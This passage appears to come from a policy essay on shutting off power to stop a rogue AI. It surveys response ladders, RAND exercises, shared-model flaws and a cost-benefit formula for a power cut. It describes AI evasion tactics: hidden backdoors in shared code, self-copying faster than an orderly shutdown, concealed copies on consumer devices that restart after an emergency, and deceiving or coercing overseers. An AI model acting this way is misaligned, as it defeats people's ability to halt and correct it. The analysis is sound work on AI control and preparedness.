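Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. A young engineer who thinks software will run control rooms in ten years may not train as an operator. The utility then struggles to fill its shifts, which gives it a reason to buy the software. Gruetzemacher classifies this kind of loss of control, in which dependence grows and human skills decline over years, as "slow capture." It counts as accidental because no AI has to plan it.

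Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker for grids than for most businesses because it relies heavily on competition, in which companies that keep close human oversight lose to those that don't. PJM's customers can't easily move to a rival grid, and the rules requiring certified operators apply to its neighbors too. Data centers do compete on cost, and they have moved further toward direct AI control.

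*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios more generally for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress might stall, and a serious blackout caused by a learned model would probably make regulators stricter. The 2003 blackout led to binding reliability standards in the United States. But regulators can reverse dependence on these systems only if enough skilled staff and spare equipment remain.

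### One model behind many systems

A utility, a data center and a relay manufacturer that appear independent may use the same general-purpose model to write or maintain their software. If that model repeatedly makes the same mistake, or deliberately inserts a hidden weakness, the flaw could affect all three.

A flaw shared by several safeguards can greatly raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million. If a shared flaw also disables all three in one case in a thousand, they fail together about a thousand times as often, yet engineers who tested each safeguard alone would find it almost as reliable as before.

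For an AI to exploit this, the flaw would have to get past code review and testing at every organization, reach the relevant equipment, and still be usable when the AI needed it. There is no public evidence that this has happened in power control. The closest documented example is AlphaEvolve, a Google AI agent that improves computer programs. According to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, it recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and sped up a critical component of the infrastructure for Gemini, Google's AI model, by 23%. AlphaEvolve was improving the kind of systems it runs on, but the reported gains were in computing and don't show that it controlled power equipment.

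Dispersed ownership makes it harder for one AI to take over the whole power supply, because it would have to defeat a utility, a grid operator, the facility's staff and perhaps several tenants, all with different equipment. Much of that equipment is decades old and runs software written before language models existed. This protection weakens as owners replace old equipment with products from the same few suppliers, particularly if those suppliers use the same AI model. There would then be fewer independent safeguards than owners.

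Dispersed ownership also makes a deliberate shutdown slower, because the authorities have to reach every owner who controls a necessary switch. A better arrangement might be to keep many owners but give each site at least one shutdown method that shares no software with the others. A mechanical breaker release would qualify, as would a simple relay program that engineers wrote without the model and could test completely.

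### The decision to cut the power

Some researchers think the weak point is the decision to cut the power, regardless of who or what runs the grid. Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last in a series of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
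| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data center companies | One missed connection is enough to defeat it |
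| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Officials would reach the last response only after the others had failed. The others could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, the AI had compromised the developer's systems, or people couldn't agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable AI could deliberately cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it.

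#### Late detection

*Infinite Potential*, from the US policy research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. RAND didn't tell participants that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until about a week into the simulated crisis. The organizers chose that delay, so it doesn't predict how long a real investigation would take.

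The real incidents at AI developers are better evidence. Anthropic found the three cases involving its Claude models when it reviewed earlier tests, after OpenAI's incident became public. A faster breaker would not have helped before anyone knew there was anything to stop. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* argues that an AI's power might grow very quickly, or grow unnoticed until too late. It describes faster shutdown mechanisms as perhaps "a minor palliative".

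#### Copies elsewhere

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centers. If it has spread beyond them, finding the hardware it runs on could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

Copying a model may take less time than an orderly shutdown. For example, one terabyte of model files would take a little over 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If operators reduced the site's load over 30 minutes, the AI would have time to copy itself elsewhere, provided it had a destination. It would be safer to disconnect the network first, which doesn't disturb the grid, and then reduce the power gradually.

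Restoring the power could also allow a misaligned AI to return. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could hide parts of itself on many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it once the emergency is over. This case is hypothetical and would require a great deal of preparation, but it shows why Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, which a power cut might do, from eliminating it.

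#### RAND's global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers what the United States could do on its own if a catastrophic AI had already spread around the world. It examines three options more extreme than cutting power to data centers, which Vermeer left out because it is too local for that situation. Vermeer still thinks such local measures are likely to be a critical part of any overall strategy.

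The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power lines. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering 10% of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 explosions. Metal siding on a windowless building weakens the pulse tenfold, so the servers inside might survive while the grid outside failed. People would then lack the power and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

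The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for an AI to spread or coordinate its copies. But the internet has many alternative routes, and hospitals, banks and emergency services need it too. The last option is to release other AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of those programs as well. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation matters most.

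Vermeer's analysis is compatible with cutting power to a single data center, but it implies that officials would have to cut it early, while the AI still depends on places that people can identify. Officials have the least evidence of a need to act at that stage.

#### Weighing the cost

A simple calculation shows how these problems combine. Let *p* be the probability that an AI will cause serious harm if nobody stops it, *L* the size of that harm, *e* the fraction that cutting the power would prevent, and *C* the cost of the cut. An official who weighs only expected costs should cut the power if

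$$p \times e \times L > C$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Situation | Harm | Fraction prevented | Cost of cutting power | Cut the power if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs at one known site | $20 billion | 80% | $1 billion | 6% |
| It also has copies elsewhere | $20 billion | 20% | $1 billion | 25% |
| It has copies, and the grid depends on it | $20 billion | 20% | $3 billion | 75% |

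Waiting for better evidence can raise the official's estimate of *p*, but it also gives the AI time to make copies, which lowers *e* and makes the power cut less useful.

Misleading information would lower the official's estimate of *p*, an AI that could restore its own power would reduce *e*, and dependence on AI would raise *C*. The view that the decision is the weak point whoever runs the grid is therefore right about copies and mostly right about late detection, because both would be problems even on a grid with no machine learning. It is less convincing about cost, because a grid that can run well without AI makes the decision easier. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about preparation in general, arguing that officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

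The harm from a power cut-off also depends on its scale. Gruetzemacher puts measures limited to a single data center in the lowest of three classes. The highest includes shutting down power systems on a large scale, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. People who think of cutting power as a national blackout will demand far too much evidence, and approval from too high a level, before disconnecting one building.

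*What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) reports that experts are still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. Governments and companies can settle much of this beforehand. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an order would have to establish, including where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A utility and a data center could write down most of the answers in an afternoon and rehearse them once a year.

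They could also agree on triggers that stop the servers automatically. Gruetzemacher recommends that such a mechanism disconnect the AI if the mechanism fails or someone tampers with it. This protects against an AI that attacks the off switch, but it also means an ordinary fault could shut down a healthy data center. If many sites used the same design, one bad software update could remove gigawatts of demand at once, the kind of sudden loss that regulators in Texas and Washington are trying to prevent. To isolate the AI quickly without dropping as much demand at once, engineers could have the mechanism cut the network immediately and then stop the servers in small groups.
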